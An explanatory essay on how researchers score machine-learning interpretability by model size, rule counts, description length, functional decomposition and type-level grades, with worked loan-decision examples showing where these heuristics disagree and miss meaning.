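# Heuristic measures of model interpretability and what they leave out about meaning

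## What it means to rate a model's interpretability

The interpretability of a machine-learning model is the degree to which a person can understand it. Researchers rate it either by asking people to read or use the model, or by computing a score from the model alone, such as its number of rules, and using that score to approximate what people would understand. These computed scores are called heuristic measures. They are common and easy to compute, but a count of rules is the same whether or not the rules make sense, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

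People want interpretable models when a correct prediction is not enough. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations* (Bibal and Frénay, 2016) lists the usual reasons. Physicians want to know the reasons for a diagnosis before they accept it, especially when it surprises them. Some countries legally require lenders to give clear reasons when they refuse credit. Experts can spot an anomaly in a model only if they can understand the model, and some users care less about its predictions than about what they can learn from it about their field.

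### Algorithms, models and representations

A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes a set of examples and returns a model. In the most common setting, each example pairs a description x (such as a loan applicant's income, age and debts) with a label y (repaid or defaulted). Rüping's doctoral thesis, *Learning Interpretable Models* (2006), gives a standard definition of the task, which is to use examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) to find a function f: X → Y that predicts the labels as closely as possible. No algorithm can search through every possible function, so each works within a family of functions that differ only in their parameters and returns one member of that family. Rüping notes in a footnote that "model" usually means the single member but in some areas means the whole family. To make clear which one is being rated, we can call the family the model type and the single member,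 with its learned structure and parameter values, the trained model.

A decision tree is one type of model. Each internal node tests a feature, such as whether income exceeds 30,000, each branch corresponds to one outcome of the test, and each leaf gives a predicted label. The same algorithm can produce a tree with three nodes for one dataset and a tree with hundreds for another.

A rule set consists of if-then statements, for example "if income is below 30,000 and debts exceed 10,000, predict default". Each rule has one or more conditions, and a reader can consider the rules one at a time.

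A support vector machine contains a formula rather than such statements. It computes a number from x, and the number's sign determines which of two labels it assigns. In general, the number is a constant plus a weighted sum of similarities between the new applicant and certain stored training examples, called support vectors. A function called the kernel defines similarity. With the linear kernel, which is the simplest, the sum reduces to one weight per feature.

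Understanding a trained model differs from understanding the algorithm that produced it and from knowing why the model is true. Rüping illustrates this with the sentence "rhinoceroses can fly". Anyone can connect its words with certain wild animals and reason about the consequences for aircraft safety, though hardly anyone believes it and it is hard to see how somebody could have come up with it. Similarly, a loan officer can follow a decision tree without knowing what algorithm built it.

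A representation is the form in which a reader sees the model. The same decision tree can appear as a diagram, a table, or a list of rules with one rule for each path from the top to a leaf. These forms give the same predictions but may differ in readability. According to *Understanding what machine learning produces*, a survey of decision trees, production rules and decision graphs, the graphic form strongly affects comprehension. Bibal and Frénay even raise the possibility that people only ever compare the interpretability of representations, or of particular drawings of them, and never that of the models themselves.

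### Heuristic measures and user-based measures

Bibal and Frénay divide the literature into heuristic measures, which apply to the model as a mathematical object, and user-based measures, which apply to its representation, since a person can judge a model only by looking at it in some form. In a short companion abstract, *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), they define heuristics as approximations of human understanding made by the machine-learning researcher. By that definition, a heuristic relies on the researcher's own judgement of what people find easy, which no user has confirmed.

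Most heuristic measures count parts of a model, such as the nodes of a tree or the rules and conditions of a rule set. These counts work well for comparing models of the same type but badly across types, because a support vector machine, for example, has no nodes to count. Researchers who want to compare across types therefore sometimes rate the type itself, which gives every support vector machine the same rating.

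User-based measures avoid this difficulty because a researcher can show the same people a tree and a support vector machine and ask which one they understand better. In other studies, participants apply the model to cases while the researcher records how often they answer correctly, how long they take and how confident they feel.

Surveys of experts are hard to carry out. Rüping points out that experts are few and their time is expensive, so a claim about interpretability often depends on the word of a single expert who has worked on the project from the start. Some people will also say they understand a model when they don't, so the researcher needs a test to identify those who do. It is also hard to separate how clear a model is from how far the reader agrees with it. Bibal and Frénay quote Rüping's remark that a survey of human experts is the most promising measure, but they don't mention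 that by the end of the same paragraph he judges surveys direct but impracticable and turns to formal measures of complexity.

Researchers can use a numerical score of interpretability to compare models or to optimise them. When two models predict about equally well, a researcher needs a criterion other than accuracy to choose between them. In optimisation, the score guides the learning itself. Rüping sets up such a task for models that combine a simple global part with local corrections, where the goal is to minimise the complexity of the global part while keeping the prediction error below a threshold ε. A computer can count the features or nodes in every candidate model it tries, whereas a panel of readers could not rate them all fast enough.

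Bibal and Frénay consider this the main advantage of heuristics, which can be included in learning through multi-objective optimisation (a search for models that do well on several criteria at once). They also claim that the user-based approach does not let researchers quantify interpretability. This claim is too strong, at least for the studies that set a task, because error rates and answer times are numbers. Those studies lack a formula that would give the number for a model nobody has yet read. Bibal and Frénay propose to close this gap by using survey results to build better heuristics.

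In *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining*, Atzmueller, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2024) estimate that researchers assess interpretability by a model's form more often than by its meaning, and that user studies are rarer than either. They attribute this mainly to effort. A researcher can read off the model type and compute the model's size much as they would compute its accuracy, whereas scoring meaning may require a knowledge base of the domain, and a user study requires participants.

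### How the problem took shape

The idea that learned models should be readable predates any agreed way of checking whether they are. A 1983 theory of inductive learning included a "comprehensibility postulate", which required the descriptions that a program induces from examples to resemble the forms in which people represent knowledge. Rule-learning researchers treated this requirement as a motive for their work, but rarely examined it beyond preferring simple models.

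Eleven years later Yves Kodratoff, a research director at the French research organisation CNRS, complained about this neglect. In the abstract of a lecture, *The Comprehensibility Manifesto* (1994), he describes preparing a talk on industrial applications of machine learning and looking for what they had in common. He found only that users demanded results they could comprehend, and were more enthusiastic the more comprehensible the results were. Otherwise the applications varied widely. Some needed very simple algorithms and others the most complex ones; some had to cope with very noisy data and others allowed no noise. Kodratoff concluded that researchers should stop giving "absolute supremacy" to the complexity of algorithms and the accuracy of results. He also admitted that the field did not understand comprehensibility, and called for objective definitions of it.

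Rüping's 2006 thesis approached interpretability through three connected and sometimes competing goals: understandability, accuracy and efficiency. Accuracy is included because one can always produce a trivial hypothesis that everyone understands but that has no connection to the data. For example, a model that predicts "repaid" for every loan applicant is easy to understand but doesn't help a bank decide whom to refuse.

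The meaning of efficiency has changed since Rüping used the term. Bibal and Frénay, who present the three goals as sub-problems of interpretability, explain efficiency as the time available to the user to grasp the model. They argue that any model would count as understandable if the user had infinite time. Rüping also asks how much time a user is willing to invest, but he applies the efficiency requirement to the technique for improving interpretability, which must run fast enough for a user to inspect a model, adjust it and look again. Bibal and Frénay's version is arguably more useful for measurement, since an experimenter can time the user.

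Rüping did not claim to have the objective definition of interpretability that Kodratoff wanted, because interpretability seemed too subjective to him. Some people prefer plots and others concise text, and some give up on a model sooner than others. In his thesis, he let the user name either a model type they find understandable or a quantity to minimise, such as the number of features. This is a sensible basis for building algorithms, but it leaves open whether the chosen quantity reflects how well the user understands the model. In 2016, Bibal and Frénay still found almost no answer to that question in the literature.

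### Form and meaning

A property of a model is syntactic if it depends only on the model's form, and semantic if it depends on what the model's terms mean. For example, a model might predict that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days. Its two rules are short and easy to apply without error, but they make no sense. A reader can't tell this from the form of the rules, and has to know what the terms mean and that the numbering of days doesn't affect the temperature.

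Researchers on rule learning have used this example to distinguish three aspects of interpretability. The syntactic aspect is whether a user can understand the knowledge in the model, as they would a textbook definition. The epistemic aspect, which other authors call justifiability, is whether that knowledge agrees with what people already know about the domain. The odd-days model fails on this aspect. The pragmatic aspect is whether the model serves the user's purpose. A forecast that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is easy to read and agrees with experience, but it will hardly satisfy someone who wants the weather explained.

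The three aspects build on one another in this scheme. A user must be able to read a model before checking it against what they know. A model that conflicts with the user's knowledge is also supposed to have little practical value, which is doubtful. Rüping cites the opposite view from data mining research, that patterns are more informative when they contradict what is already known, and a scientist who hopes to learn from a model would probably agree.

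Bibal and Frénay, by contrast, treat interpretability, understandability and comprehensibility as names for one concept, and separate it from justifiability, usability, acceptability and interestingness. These four all require interpretability, since nobody can check a model against domain knowledge without understanding it, but they are not part of it. On this view, a perfectly interpretable model can still be unjustifiable or unacceptable, as the odd-days model is.

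Looking only at a model's form is a more serious fault in a measure if interpretability includes agreement with knowledge, because a count of rules then misses part of what it is meant to measure. If that agreement is a separate concept, someone could defend the count as a measure of interpretability itself and assess justifiability with another measure. Bibal and Frénay, following the computer scientist Alex Freitas, instead list it as a limitation that heuristics deal only with syntactic interpretability.

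They have good reason, because readers must grasp what a model means before they can judge whether it agrees with what they know. Rüping uses the dictionary sense of "to understand", which is to grasp the meaning of something, and holds that a person understands a formal construct if they can relate it to the corresponding things in the world and reason about what follows. By this test, a person can understand "Rhinoceroses can fly" even though it is false. But they cannot understand even a three-node tree over features named V17 and V42 unless they know what those names stand for. Atzmueller and colleagues note that people may be unable to understand a very concise model directly if its feature names are non-descriptive, even though its syntax is readable.

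The two kinds of heuristic measure leave out different things. A type-level rating, which gives one grade to all decision trees and another to all support vector machines, does not depend on the trained model, so a tree with three nodes and a tree with hundreds receive the same grade. A size measure does depend on the trained model, but only on its form. A medical tree with five nodes still has five if someone replaces the test "temperature above 38 °C" with "admitted on an odd-numbered day".

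## Rating a model by its size and structure

The basic argument for rating models by size is that people can't take in a whole model if it is too large, whatever its parts mean. Ghose and Ravindran (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle*, give typical comparisons: a decision tree of depth 5 is easier to understand than one of depth 50, and people may prefer a linear model with 10 terms to one with 100. They call the evidence anecdotal, but few readers would dispute the comparisons at these extremes.

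Counting also takes almost no effort, and two researchers who count the same parts of the same model get the same number. A researcher can also fix the size in advance and search for the most accurate model of that size. Ghose and Ravindran first train a large model, called the oracle, and use its uncertainty about each training example to decide which examples a small model should learn from. On a toy dataset, an ordinary tree of depth 5 reached an F1 score of 0.63 (F1 is a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1). A tree of depth 5 trained with the oracle's help reached 0.77, and the oracle reached 0.84. Researchers need a measure of size to claim that the tree improved without growing.

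Such measures are common. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, publishes a catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, and its entry on size lists about fifty papers from 1995 to 2024. Besides counting nodes, rules or conditions, researchers measure tree depth or count the features whose importance exceeds some threshold, and a few use the file size in bytes.

### Counting the parts of a rule list

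Suppose a bank uses this short rule list:

1. If debts exceed 10,000 and income is below 30,000, predict default.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has made more than three late payments, predict default.
3. Otherwise, predict repaid.

The list has two rules, or three if we count the last line, which applies to everyone left over. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, use the total number of conditions instead. They call the number of conditions in a rule its length, and define the interpretability index of a rule set R as the sum of the lengths:

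Int(R) = Σ length(r), over all rules r in R.

For the bank's list the index is 2 + 1 = 3, since the last line has no conditions.

A decision tree can make the same predictions. It first tests for late payments and predicts default if there are more than three. Otherwise it tests debts, and if they exceed 10,000, it tests income. This tree has seven nodes, of which three are internal and four are leaves. Its depth is three because the longest path contains three tests. A tree that starts with debts has to test late payments on both branches, so it needs nine nodes.

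A linear model can make these predictions too. It gives two points for more than three late payments, one for debts above 10,000 and one for income below 30,000, and predicts default at two or more points. Its size is the number of non-zero weights, which is three. Researchers leave out the zero weights because a feature with weight zero doesn't affect the sum.

The size of a model therefore depends on how someone writes it down. Margot and Luta convert trees into rules, one per leaf, before they compute the index. The seven-node tree becomes four rules with one, two, three and three conditions, so its index is nine. That is three times the index of the original list, although no prediction has changed. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, point out that rules taken from trees can be longer than necessary because some of their conditions are there only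 because the tree structure requires them.

The index also gives 100 rules of length 1 the same value as a single rule of length 100. Margot and Luta admit this "may be debatable". A reader can check each short rule separately, but the long rule applies only if all 100 conditions hold.

Margot and Luta make the index one part of a larger score. An algorithm's simplicity score is the lowest index among the algorithms being compared divided by that algorithm's index, so the simplest algorithm scores 1. They call the weighted sum of simplicity, accuracy and stability "interpretability", where stability is how much the rules stay the same when the algorithm learns from a second sample. In their experiments, they weight the three parts equally.

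Because simplicity is relative, adding a third algorithm can reverse the order of the first two. For example, two perfectly stable algorithms with accuracy scores of 0.5 and 0.7 and indices of 3 and 4 have simplicity scores of 1 and 0.75, which give them overall scores of 0.83 and 0.82. Adding an algorithm with an index of 1 lowers their simplicity scores to 0.33 and 0.25 and their overall scores to 0.61 and 0.65, so the second now ranks higher. Margot and Luta warn that the score makes sense only within a given set of algorithms. Still, it is strange that a third model can change which of the other two counts as more interpretable, since nobody has to read it to understand them.

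Low accuracy also does little to lower a simple model's score in this average. On a dataset of white wines, a tree algorithm made only 13% fewer errors than a rule that always guesses the most common quality grade. The tree algorithm still scored 0.71 for interpretability because it was stable and had a simplicity score of 0.99.

### Conditions evaluated per prediction

Someone who wants to know why a bank refused one applicant doesn't need to read the whole model. In *Improving the Interpretability of Classification Rules Discovered by an Ant Colony Algorithm*, Otero and Freitas (2016) object that ordinary size measures don't account for how a model uses its rules to make a prediction. They propose the prediction-explanation size, the average number of conditions the model evaluates to predict a label.

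In an ordered list of rules, Otero and Freitas count the conditions of the rule that makes the prediction and of every rule before it. The earlier rules are part of the explanation because the later rule applies only when none of them does. If a list has three rules with three conditions each and the second rule makes the prediction, the count is six.

One list can be simpler than another by this measure but more complex by total conditions. Suppose 100 people apply to the bank. The first rule covers 10 of them, the second covers another 10, and the other 80 reach the last line. Each decision takes two conditions for the first group and three for everyone else, so the average is (10 × 2 + 90 × 3) / 100 = 2.9.

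Suppose the bank adds a rule at the top of the list that predicts repaid if savings exceed 5,000, and that 70 applicants have such savings, all of them among the 80 for whom the old list already predicted repayment. The new list makes the same predictions for all 100 applicants. It has four conditions instead of three, so it is larger by the index of Margot and Luta. But it checks only one condition for 70 applicants, three for 10 and four for 20, so the average falls to 1.8.

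Either list could count as simpler. An auditor who has to approve the whole model has less to read in the original, while a clerk who explains decisions one at a time has less to read in the new one. The average number of conditions per prediction also depends on who applies. If none of the 100 applicants had savings, the average for the new list would be 3.9, although the list would not change.

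Otero and Freitas used the measure to compare nine rule-learning algorithms on 32 datasets. One of their own algorithms produces unordered rules and, when several apply to a case, uses the one with the highest quality score. It had the lowest prediction-explanation size on 29 of the datasets. For one patient in a dataset on skin diseases, it used one rule with three conditions. An ordered list needed 10 conditions in seven rules to make the same prediction, and a version that combines all the applicable rules needed 12 conditions in two rules.

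The figure of 3 is arguably too low, because a reader also has to know that no better rule applies to the patient to confirm that this rule is the right one to use. Otero and Freitas count the rules that failed in an ordered list, but not the rules that a reader would have to eliminate here.

Yang and van Leeuwen illustrate this problem with flight delays. One rule gives a delay probability of 0.72 for flights in winter snow, and another gives 0.35 for evening departures from large airports. A flight that leaves a large airport at 18:30 on a snowy day in December satisfies both. If the program ranks the snow rule higher, the evening rule means "0.35, unless a higher-ranked rule applies", but the printed rule doesn't show this exception. They avoid the ranking by setting the delay probability for such a flight to the proportion of delays among all flights that satisfy either rule.

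### Minimum description length

A model with fewer conditions is of little use if it makes many more errors. Minimum description length (MDL) measures a model's size and its errors in the same unit, bits. For example, a sender might have to transmit the labels of 100 loan applicants to a receiver who already has all their other details. The sender can transmit a model and then correct its mistakes. MDL selects the model that makes the whole message shortest. A larger model takes more bits to send, but it may save more bits than that on corrections.

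We can work this out for the bank's first list, using Yang and van Leeuwen's method of encoding rules. Suppose there are eight features, each with 16 candidate thresholds. The second rule, on late payments, then takes 12 bits:

- 3 bits for the number of conditions, which can be anything from one to eight (log₂ 8 = 3)
- 3 bits for which of the eight features it uses
- 1 bit to indicate that the condition has one threshold and not two
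- 1 bit to indicate whether the value must lie above or below the threshold
- 4 bits for which of the 16 thresholds it is (log₂ 16 = 4)

The first rule has two conditions. There are 28 ways to choose two features out of eight, so the rule takes 3 + log₂ 28 + 2 × 6 ≈ 19.8 bits. Transmitting the number of rules takes about 2.5 bits, and 1 bit is saved because the order of the two rules makes no difference. The whole model takes 33.3 bits.

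The sender can correct the model's mistakes by identifying the applicants it gets wrong. If there are k of them, this takes log₂ C(100, k) bits, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k applicants out of 100. Suppose the model gets nine applicants wrong with the first rule alone and five wrong with both. The corrections take 40.8 bits in the first case and 26.2 in the second. Adding the second rule shortens the corrections by 14.6 bits and lengthens the model's description by 12, so under MDL the second rule is worth keeping.

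Now suppose the sender writes every threshold as a 16-bit integer instead of picking it from 16 candidates. The second rule then takes 24 bits, more than the 14.6 it saves, so the model without it scores better under MDL, even though only the encoding has changed and the rules and their errors are the same.

Yang and van Leeuwen acknowledge that a model's length depends on the encoding, and note that choosing an encoding amounts to choosing how probable each model is before seeing the data. In their method, the researcher sets the number of candidate thresholds. They suggest basing it on which differences in a feature's value matter in practice, so some domain knowledge can affect the score. But once that number is set, a condition on income takes as many bits as a condition on shoe size with the same number of thresholds.

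They also handle errors differently, because their rules predict probabilities. The more probability the model assigned to the correct label, the fewer bits it takes to encode that label. Encoding that a flight was late takes about 0.5 bits if the model assigned that outcome a probability of 0.72, and 2.7 bits if it assigned 0.15. Each rule also adds bits because the algorithm estimated the probabilities from the same data.

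*Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL*, by Proenca and van Leeuwen, applies a different code to ordered rule lists and describes the resulting problem as completely parameter-free. This is convenient because the user does not have to set a weight between accuracy and size. The choice of code still affects the result. Yang and van Leeuwen criticise the codes in two older programs, RIPPER and C4.5, as largely intuitive and possibly wasteful of bits.

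Minimum description length (MDL) is well justified as a way to choose a model that fits the data without being needlessly complex. It is harder to justify as a measure of how much effort a model takes to read, because a condition such as "more than three late payments" reads the same whether its threshold was encoded in 4 bits or 16.

### How large is too large?

Size measures can rank models, but they don't establish when a model becomes too large to understand. Some researchers have looked to psychology for a limit. In *Combining Mental Fit and Data Fit for Classification Rule Selection* (2003), the statisticians Weihs and Sondhauss drew on George Miller's paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). On this view, people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, so a model with more elements than that is too complex for them.

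Miller's paper gives only weak support for such a cap. He reviewed experiments in which people identified single stimuli, such as tones of different pitch, and began to confuse them when there were more than about seven. In other experiments, people could repeat about seven unrelated items from memory after hearing them once. Reading a rule list is a different task because the reader can look back at the list. Miller suspected that the number seven recurred by coincidence.

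The limit on memory also applies to chunks, Miller's term for units the person already knows. People who learn to group binary digits and rename each group can remember much longer strings. An experienced loan officer might think of "debts above 10,000 and income below 30,000" as one thing, an overstretched borrower, while a beginner has to remember two facts. To apply Miller's limit to a model, we would have to know what its conditions mean to the reader, and we can't learn that by counting them.

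Researchers who set a size limit without drawing on psychology don't agree on one either. Ghose and Ravindran note that some people might consider a tree of depth 15 interpretable, while others would stop at 10. It can also be unclear what to limit. For a model that combines many small trees, size could mean the depth of the trees, the number of trees, or both.

Otero and Freitas cite a study in which users considered 41 rules too many to analyse, and another in which a user went through 29,050 rules and picked out 220 interesting ones. These cases conflict less than they seem to, because someone searching for interesting rules can judge each one separately and discard most of them, without having to understand how all 29,050 work together.

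### Measuring the function instead of its written form

The bank's rule list, its trees and its points system have different sizes even though they make the same predictions. One way to avoid this discrepancy is to measure the predictions instead. In *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) propose three measures that need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any type of model.

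They begin by splitting the prediction function f into parts:

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + IA(x)

Here f₀ is the average prediction, each fⱼ is the main effect of one feature, and IA(x) is the remainder, which is due to interactions between features. To estimate the main effect of income, for example, they take cases with similar incomes, change the income slightly and nothing else, and average the change in the prediction. Adding up these changes from the lowest income to the highest gives a curve.

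The number of features used (NF) counts the features that affect the predictions. For each feature, the researcher takes a sample of cases, replaces the feature's value in each with one from another case, and checks whether any prediction changes. A small sample can miss a feature that rarely affects the predictions. In a test with decision trees on housing data, the estimate was off by 0.28 features on average with samples of 10 cases, and exactly right with samples of 500.

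Interaction strength (IAS) is the share of the variation in the predictions that the main effects fail to reproduce:

IAS = Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f₀)²

In this formula, g(x) is the average prediction plus all the main effects, and the sums are over the cases in the data. If IAS is 0, each feature contributes to the prediction independently of the others.

Suppose f is the bank's first rule alone, with 1 for default and 0 for repaid, and that half of the applicants have high debts and half have low incomes, independently of each other. The four combinations are then equally common, and f is 1 only for applicants with both problems, so its average is 0.25. Each problem has a main effect of 0.5, so g is −0.25 for applicants with neither problem, 0.25 for those with one and 0.75 for those with both. In every case g differs from f by 0.25. The numerator is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 and the denominator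 is 0.75, so IAS is one third, which is a substantial interaction even though the rule is easy to read.

The result also depends on which of the model's outputs the researcher chooses. The points system adds up separate points for late payments, debts and income, so the total number of points has an interaction strength of 0. The final label has an interaction strength above 0, because high debts don't change the label of someone who already has more than three late payments.

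Main-effect complexity (MEC) describes the shape of the curves. The researcher approximates each curve with straight segments, adding segments until they capture at least 95% of the curve's variation or reach a preset maximum, and then counts the coefficients needed. A straight line has a complexity of 1. The final score is an average over all features, with more weight given to those with larger effects.

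Molnar and colleagues note that these measures can rate short decision trees as complex. In their experiment on predicting the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, a tree of depth two that used a single feature had a main-effect complexity of 3.0, while a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, had 1.7. The tree scores higher because its predictions jump from one level to another and the approximation needs extra segments for the jumps, although a reader who sees the tree itself would have no trouble following them.

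On the other hand, the measures can identify simple behaviour in a model that looks complicated. Molnar and colleagues searched for models that predict the quality of white wine on a scale from 0 to 10 with low error and low values on all three complexity measures. One of the 27 models they found was a support vector machine with an interaction strength of 0 and a main-effect complexity of 1. Its kernel formula is hard to read, but a reader could summarise its predictions with one number for each of its 11 features. Its average error was 0.58, while the most accurate model had an error of 0.41 and an interaction strength of 0.64.

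They make the fairly modest claim that if a model scores low on all three measures, plots and other summaries of its behaviour will be shorter and more reliable. They support this with a simulation in which a plot of a feature's average effect represented individual cases less well as interaction strength increased. This is good evidence about the plots, but it doesn't show how well people understand them.

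Later work on automated model selection has adopted and modified these measures. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of methods for tuning models towards several goals at once, restates interaction strength and main-effect complexity, and says the number of features is often a suitable proxy for a model's complexity and therefore its interpretability. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) keeps the number of features but replaces the other two measures with simpler counts of the pairs of features that interact and the features whose effect is not monotone, meaning that raising the feature's value sometimes raises the prediction and sometimes lowers it. By the first count, every pair of features in the bank's three-condition list interacts.

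### Running time and circuit size

Researchers now use similar measures for systems that are much harder to read than a rule list. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses the rewards its actions bring to learn a policy, or procedure for choosing actions. A policy can be a tree, a program, a linear formula or a neural network, and these have no common part to count.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler and colleagues (2025) avoid human evaluators because user studies are expensive. They instead measure how long a policy takes to compute an action and how much memory it uses. They argue that these measures are adequate proxies for simulatability, Zachary Lipton's term for how well a person can work through a model's calculation. They also train compact programs to imitate neural networks, which gives them simpler policies for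 comparison.

Running time is a plausible proxy for the number of steps in a calculation, and a person can't work through millions of steps. For shorter calculations, running time is a weaker guide to whether a person can follow the steps. A processor can do many multiplications at once, which doesn't help someone calculating by hand. Two programs that run equally fast may also differ in whether a reader recognises what each step is for. The proxy needs testing on people, and some user studies have counted the operations in a model to do this.

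Researchers have begun to count the connections a language model uses for a particular ability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) in which most of the weights are zero. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a computer program, they removed parts of the network until only those needed for the task remained. They call what remains a circuit, and compare the interpretability of different networks by the number of connections in their circuits.

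Networks with fewer non-zero weights had smaller circuits but were less capable, and making the networks larger improved this trade-off. Besides counting connections, Gao and colleagues examined individual circuits and found parts that corresponded to recognisable concepts, which they could not have learned from the count. A small circuit also covers only the task the researchers chose, so the circuit for closing quotation marks may be easy to follow while the rest of the network remains obscure.

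## Rating a model by the type of algorithm

A support vector machine has no nodes to count, so researchers comparing it with a decision tree often grade the two types of algorithm instead, by what each lets a reader find out. Counting the numbers each model stores wouldn't help much, because it would treat a threshold in a tree and a coordinate of a support vector as equally hard to read.

### Three yes-or-no criteria

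Andreas Backhaus and Udo Seiffert worked on spectral data, in which each example has measurements at many wavelengths. In *Quantitative Measurements of model interpretability for the analysis of spectral data* (2013), they complained that interpretability had so far been "more or less subjective" and suggested several quantitative measures of how well a model helps people interpret the data. In *Classification in high-dimensional spectral data* (2014), they compared the accuracy, interpretability and size of several types of model on three real datasets.

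Bibal and Frénay take a much coarser scale from the 2014 paper. A type of model gets one point for each of these criteria it satisfies:

- It can select features from the input.
- It can provide data points that are typical of each class.
- Its parameters directly encode information about the decision boundary, which is where the prediction switches from one class to another.

This scale rates a model only by what its type of algorithm is able to do, so two models of the same type always get the same rating. A quantitative measure can at least take different values for them.

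Support vector machines get 1 out of 3. They satisfy the boundary criterion because the stored support vectors and the kernel determine where the boundary lies. But the support vectors are usually the training examples closest to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so they are poor examples of their class. In the loan data, they would be the applicants hardest to classify. *Border-sensitive learning in generalized learning vector quantization* similarly contrasts methods that place typical points inside each class with methods that look for the borders. Most kernels also combine all the features into one similarity score, so the reader can't tell which features matter.

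Models based on prototypes do better on this scale. A prototype is an artificial example with a label, and the model gives each new case the label of the nearest prototype. Learning vector quantization (LVQ) is a family of algorithms that adjust the prototypes during training. According to *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models* (Ghosh, Tino and Bunte, 2020), the basic version satisfies the criterion on typical data points. A later version also learns how much weight to give each feature when it measures distance, which satisfies the criterion on features.

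In *Detection of extragalactic Ultra-Compact Dwarfs and Globular Clusters using Explainable AI techniques*, Mohammadi, Mutatiina and colleagues (2022) go further and claim all three points for LVQ with learned distances. They count the feature weights as feature selection because a user could remove the features with low weights. A support vector machine with a linear kernel also has one weight per feature, so by that standard it should get 2 points rather than the 1 given to support vector machines in general.

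Mohammadi and colleagues used 23 measurements of 7,737 objects to distinguish compact star systems in a galaxy cluster from foreground stars and background galaxies. For a fair comparison with a random forest, they trained as many LVQ models as the forest had trees and combined their votes. The claim of three points applies to a single LVQ model, but following a vote requires looking at the prototypes of every model.

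Even a single prototype model can be hard to interpret. Some versions of LVQ use a kernel, which lets them handle data given only as similarities between examples. Hofmann, Schleif and colleagues (2014), in *Learning interpretable kernelized prototype-based models*, note that these versions still represent the data by typical prototypes but usually lose their interpretability, because each prototype is a combination of data points. Such a model could satisfy the criterion on typical data points without giving the reader an example to look at.

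### Why all models of one type tie

Let t(m) be the type of a trained model m. A type-level rating s depends only on the type, so we can write it as

s(m) = g(t(m))

for some function g. If two models m₁ and m₂ have the same type, then t(m₁) = t(m₂), and so s(m₁) = s(m₂), however much their structures differ. Bibal and Frénay list this as a limitation of the three criteria. Models of different types often tie as well because there are only four possible grades, and two types can both score 1 by satisfying different criteria.

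The ties also make the rating useless for guiding a learning algorithm that chooses among models of one type. Suppose the algorithm minimises error(m) + λ(3 − s(m)), where λ sets how much interpretability matters. If all the candidates are decision trees, the second term is the same for each. The algorithm then returns the most accurate tree, no matter how large it is or how high we set λ.

Comparisons between types can go wrong too. Suppose a bank has a linear support vector machine with two features. With amounts in thousands, it computes

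debts − income + 20

and predicts default if the result is positive. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 10,000 gets 10 − 40 + 20 = −10, so the model predicts repayment. The whole model consists of three numbers, and most people could apply it in their heads.

The bank also has a prototype model with 400 prototypes, 20 features and a learned weight for each feature, so it contains 8,000 coordinates and 20 weights. To classify one applicant by hand, a clerk would have to calculate 400 distances, each from 20 weighted squared differences. Under the grading by Mohammadi and colleagues, this model gets 3 out of 3 and the support vector machine gets 1.

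Now suppose the bank reduces the prototype model to income and debts, weighted equally, and keeps only two prototypes. The default prototype has an income of 25,000 and debts of 15,000, and the repayment prototype has an income of 35,000 and debts of 5,000. The applicant above has a squared distance of 15² + 5² = 250 from the default prototype and 5² + 5² = 50 from the repayment prototype, so this model also predicts repayment. It agrees with the support vector machine on every applicant, apart from exact ties, because the two models have the same boundary. The points equally far from both prototypes lie on the line where debts equal income minus 20,000, which is also where the support vector machine's formula gives zero.

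The two models therefore get different grades for the same predictions. This is partly justified, because the prototypes show the reader two example applicants and the formula doesn't. It is much harder to justify giving the model with two prototypes the same grade as the model with 400.

### Charts, tables and composite scores

Many researchers rank types of model without stating their criteria. They draw a chart with accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other, and place each type along a falling line or curve. David Gunning, who worked on explainable AI for the US defence research agency DARPA, published one such ranking. *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) combines his ranking and several others into one chart. On that chart, deep neural networks are the most accurate and least explainable, followed by ensembles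 (models that combine many others), support vector machines, decision trees and linear regression.

According to Herm and colleagues, these charts derive from a comparison in statistics between interpretability and flexibility. Flexibility, the range of functions a method can fit, is a property of the type of algorithm, whereas accuracy depends on the data. A linear model can be as accurate as a neural network if the true relationship is close to linear.

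Other authors simply divide the types of algorithm into two groups. Herm and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues for the view that many simpler models are interpretable in themselves, while deep neural networks need a separate method to explain them. This division implies nothing about accuracy, but it still gives all decision trees the same rating.

A composite score can break such ties by combining the grade for type with a count of the model's parts. Suppose we divide the grade by 3, and score size as the smallest count among the models divided by the model's own count. The bank's support vector machine scores 1/3 for type and 1 for size. The model with 400 prototypes scores 1 for type and 3/8,020, or almost 0, for size. The support vector machine wins by 0.67 to 0.50 if type has a weight of 0.5, but loses by 0.53 to 0.70 if type has a weight of 0.7. The order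 changes at a weight of about 0.6, and we have no basis in the models or their readers for choosing a weight above or below that. The composite also brings back the original problem, since it counts a weight in one model as equal to a coordinate in the other.

Ratings by type are more useful before training, when there is no trained model to measure. A hospital that has to explain its diagnoses can't train every kind of model and test them all on its doctors, so it needs a way to shortlist them. The type determines what a reader will have to work with. A tree provides a path for each patient and a linear model provides weights, while a deep network provides neither in a form anyone can follow. Bibal and Frénay suggest a similar procedure, based on an idea by Weihs and Sondhauss. The researcher first finds out which representation a group of users understands best, then looks for the most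 accurate model that can take that form.

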